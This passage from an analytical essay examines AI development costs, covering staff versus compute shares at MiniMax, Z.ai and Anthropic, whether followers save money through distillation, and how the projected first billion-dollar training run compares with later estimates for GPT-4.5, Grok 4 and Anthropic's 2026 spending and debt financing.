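| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |

R&D compute was the largest item at all three companies. The table implies that MiniMax spent $142 million on it in nine months, almost exactly what Denain and Wu reported for twelve months. One of the two figures is probably wrong. If the twelve-month figure is wrong, final training runs took up less than 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute.

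Anthropic's column is the least certain, because it comes from press reports of the company's projections. A more recent source, *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), relays a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft prospectus and gives higher spending for 2025, with operating expenses of $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went on compute and infrastructure. That leaves 42% for staff and everything else, instead of 30%. The proportions may have changed since then, as Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's count.

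These accounts allow only a loose test of the study's finding that staff make up 29% to 49% of development costs. Staff account for 25% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, slightly below the study's range. The company figures include employees who do not develop models, which raises the staff share, but lower pay in China reduces it. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, so an American developer with the same number of staff per chip would have a higher share. For Anthropic, the accounts give only an upper limit on staff costs.

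### Can followers skip the experiments?

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that learns the answer from a competitor could build a similar model for much less. It could read published research, hire people who know the methods, study how a rival's model behaves, or train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Even knowing that something is possible helps a company decide what to try.

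If this saves many experiments, followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not clearly fit it. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of using more than 13 million exchanges to distill its Claude models, which would help explain MiniMax's higher share. But most of the gap between MiniMax and OpenAI disappears when the Hailuo models are excluded, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

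Individual models provide better evidence. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several other developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, which was the first. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

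Distillation can also save a lot of computing, but the smaller models lose some of the original model's ability. On a test taken from the AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers aimed for and worse on other tasks.

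*Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not by the factor of ten that separates many Chinese and open-model developers from the leaders. Leaders can also copy good ideas from followers and keep their strongest models private. A follower still has to train its own model. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead, even if the follower knew what to do on the day the leader's model came out.

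## The billion-dollar projection against later costs

Final training runs are a minority of what leading developers spend on computing, but the billion-dollar projection is about a single final run. Cottier and colleagues started from the most expensive model they knew of, GPT-4 at $40 million in March 2023, and assumed that the record would keep rising at 2.4x per year. It then has to grow 25-fold:

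$40 million × 2.4^t = $1 billion, so t = ln 25 / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.7 years

That puts the first billion-dollar run in November 2026, which the paper rounds to the start of 2027.

### How firm the date is

The high end of the growth rate's 90% interval moves the billion-dollar date about eight months earlier, and the low end moves it about a year later. The date moves further if GPT-4 cost $12 million or $160 million, the limits of the study's error range.

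| GPT-4's cost | $1 billion at 2.0x per year | at 2.4x | at 2.9x |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | August 2029 | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| $40 million | November 2027 | November 2026 | March 2026 |
| $160 million | November 2025 | April 2025 | December 2024 |

The dates in the corners of the table are unlikely, since the two numbers would both have to be badly off in the same direction. But even the dates in the middle row and column range from April 2025 to April 2028.

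The projection also depends on its starting model. The 2.4x rate describes cost growth across frontier models as a group, but the projection applies it to the most expensive one, GPT-4. GPT-4 cost about four times as much as the median 2023 model in Epoch AI's cost table, which cost about $10 million. Starting from that median, the cost of a typical frontier model growing at the same rate would not reach $1 billion until around the end of 2028.

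The record cost also tends to rise in jumps. In the same table, it went from $4 million in December 2019 (OpenAI Five) to only $5 million in November 2022 (GPT-3.5), and then GPT-4 raised it eightfold in less than four months. At 2.4x per year, extrapolating from GPT-3.5 would put the first billion-dollar run at the end of 2028, and extrapolating from Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took the record in July 2024 at $50 million, would put it at the end of 2027. A projection from GPT-4 gives an earlier date because GPT-4 was so expensive for its time.

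Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to rise much faster than the trend line. According to Cottier and colleagues, he said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion within the next two years. The trend line reaches only about $190 million at the end of 2024 and does not reach $10 billion until mid-2029.

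Amodei may have known about training runs that outsiders did not. He may also have been counting something broader than amortized cost, the study's main measure. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, so a run on a billion dollars' worth of chips would not have been unusual in 2024. The paper treats his figure as an amortized cost, and no public estimate of that cost for a 2024 model comes close to it.

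### GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

Two models from 2025 allow a better test. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 mostly in 2024 and released it in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the rental price, giving a 10th and a 90th percentile for each: 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The evidence on the cluster includes satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives:

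63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

If the three estimates err independently, an 80% range for the total is roughly $200 million to $750 million.

Because this is a cloud-price cost, the comparable figure for GPT-4 is $78 million at cloud prices, not the amortized $40 million. The cost rose about fivefold in just under two years, or 2.3x per year. That is slightly below the study's 2.5x per year for cloud prices, but well within the error of either number.

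The cost of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, looks more like an acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million to train, compared with about $305 million in the projection for that month. Even at 2.9x per year, the top of the interval, the projection reaches only $470 million. Costs grew about 3x per year from GPT-4's $40 million to Grok 4.

The estimate starts from 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for a little over 100 days. Epoch AI took what was known about the training of the previous model, Grok 3, and assumed how far xAI had scaled it up. It then priced the chip-hours in two ways:

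- At rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, the median cost was $490 million.
- Epoch AI also worked out how quickly purchased chips lose value as hardware improves, charged the run for its share of that time, and added electricity. The median was again $490 million.

The electricity came to 310 GWh. At the assumed price of 8 to 20 cents per kWh, it cost between $25 million and $62 million, so nearly all of the total is hardware.

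Both methods use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement supports a price of about $2 an hour but not the figure of 246 million hours. That figure rests largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI says are often vague. The 2024 study allowed for chip-hours to be wrong by a factor of three. An error of that size would put the cost of Grok 4 anywhere from about $160 million to $1.5 billion, a range that includes both the projection and $1 billion.

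The comparison with GPT-4 has another problem. In the study, cloud prices were about twice the amortized cost, but for Grok 4 the two are equal. The growth rate therefore depends on which GPT-4 figure goes at the start:

| | Amortized cost | Cloud-price cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | $40 million | $78 million |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | no estimate | about $390 million |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | $490 million | $490 million |
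| Growth per year, GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 3.0x | 2.2x |

Part of the gap may come from a change in the amortization method. The study's formula first subtracts the value that hardware loses before a run begins, but Epoch AI doesn't mention this deduction when describing its Grok 4 calculation. Without it, GPT-4's estimated cost would be about $70 million, and cost growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 would be 2.3x per year.

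Grok 4 is therefore weak evidence that cost growth has sped up, because its cost is either well above the 2.4x trend or a little below it, depending on the measure. The growth in training compute is easier to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, or growth of 3.9x per year, which is close to the long-run compute trend.

### Has any run cost a billion dollars?

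The projected month has now passed. In early December 2026, Epoch AI's cost table contained no model at $1 billion or more. Grok 4 was the most expensive entry and the most recent. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest training cost to date from Epoch's database, through July 2026, and puts it at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Since the chart uses Epoch's estimates, it can't confirm them independently.

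The lack of a billion-dollar entry in the table is poor evidence that no training run has cost that much. The table omits OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its GPT-5 and GPT-6 series, Google's Gemini 3 and 4, and all of Anthropic's Claude models. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You notes that data on the training compute of closed frontier models has been limited since early 2025. Estimating a run's cost means multiplying its compute or chip-hours by a price, which can't be done without one of those figures.

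Starting from Grok 4's estimated $490 million, growth of 2.4x per year would have brought the cost of the largest runs to $1 billion in about ten months, in May 2026. At 3x per year, it would have taken eight months. A billion-dollar run by the end of 2026 is therefore quite likely if the Grok 4 estimate is roughly right and the largest runs kept growing. But this is another extrapolation, so it can't serve as a test of the original one.

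### What company budgets can and cannot show

Company accounts are more up to date than estimates for single models. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That quarterly spending is equivalent to close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times the 2023 figure.

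OpenAI's spending has grown about 3x per year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but from a higher base. Media reports put it at $16 billion in 2025, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Both budgets have grown faster than the trend of 2.4x per year in the cost of a training run.

These totals include computing for serving users as well as for developing models. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 ahead of its stock-market listing, may separate the two, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives one combined amount for the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, and no figure for training.

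Outsiders can't easily estimate training costs from the cost of serving customers either. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the filing omits how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) Anthropic handled for customers and what each one cost. It also omits how much of its contracted capacity is in use.

Anthropic spent about $19 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, but that total doesn't establish whether any single run cost a billion dollars. As a rough calculation, suppose that 60% went on R&D, as Epoch AI's "somewhat speculative" figures for 2025 imply, and that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024. Anthropic would then have spent about $1.1 billion on all its final runs together, or about $2.5 billion with MiniMax's share of 22.6%. Either amount could include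 a billion-dollar run or be split among several smaller ones. If revenue growth has shifted more of the computing towards customers, as seems likely, both estimates are too high.

Prices also complicate the comparison. About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter spending was for short-term compute, which Strauss and O'Reilly describe as priced well above the company's long-term contracts. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% during the year, so the same run on the same number of chips would cost about 30% more at those prices.

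Accounting rules will also make future totals harder to compare with past ones. Anthropic used to buy computing mainly as a cloud service and record the expense as capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and accounts for these leases more like investments, spreading the cost over time.

### Who can keep paying

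Developments since 2024 mostly support the paper's prediction that only the best-funded organisations would keep up. By You's estimate, five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs at Google and Meta) probably had the most computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry as a whole. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

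The paper's claim seems to depend on a developer having the money up front, or investors willing to provide it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic avoided this constraint. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, the company announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan. Lenders have since committed nearly that much.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the hardware and leases it to Anthropic for five years. It repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the hardware, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

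The other $4.5 billion has no such protection. Those lenders charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion, although part of the difference is because the protected lenders are repaid first. A further $15.2 billion, with similar support from Google, is funding five data centers.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. The interest rates support this, since even lenders without a guarantee asked for less than three percentage points more. But a supplier that profits when Anthropic expands guaranteed most of the money. A developer without such a supplier, or without Anthropic's revenue growth, would probably get worse terms or no loan. The case therefore fits the paper's prediction, except that a developer can rely on good backers instead of cash.

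Revenue has also grown quickly enough to reassure lenders. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's spending commitments are growing too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at about $448 billion. Spread evenly, that is about $105 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue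 was running at $68 billion a year.

Anthropic says in the filing that most of its revenue depends on usage, much of it without long-term contracts, while its compute commitments last for years. In the third quarter its compute costs rose 77% and its revenue 47%, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. These figures cover only one quarter, and $2 billion of the expenses was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Still, if revenue grew more slowly than compute costs for a long time, lenders would be less willing to finance the next expansion.

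If funding continues, the supply of chips is likely to become the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They have grown faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five.

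After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry builds. You calculates that keeping up 4x growth would then require total investment in AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

More recent data suggest that supply is growing more slowly than the 3x in this example. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x per year since 2024. If the computing used in the largest training runs grew only that fast, and a dollar continued to buy 49% more computing each year, their cost would grow about 1.7x per year. Rising from $1 billion to $10 billion would then take more than four years, compared with a little over two and a half at 2.4x.
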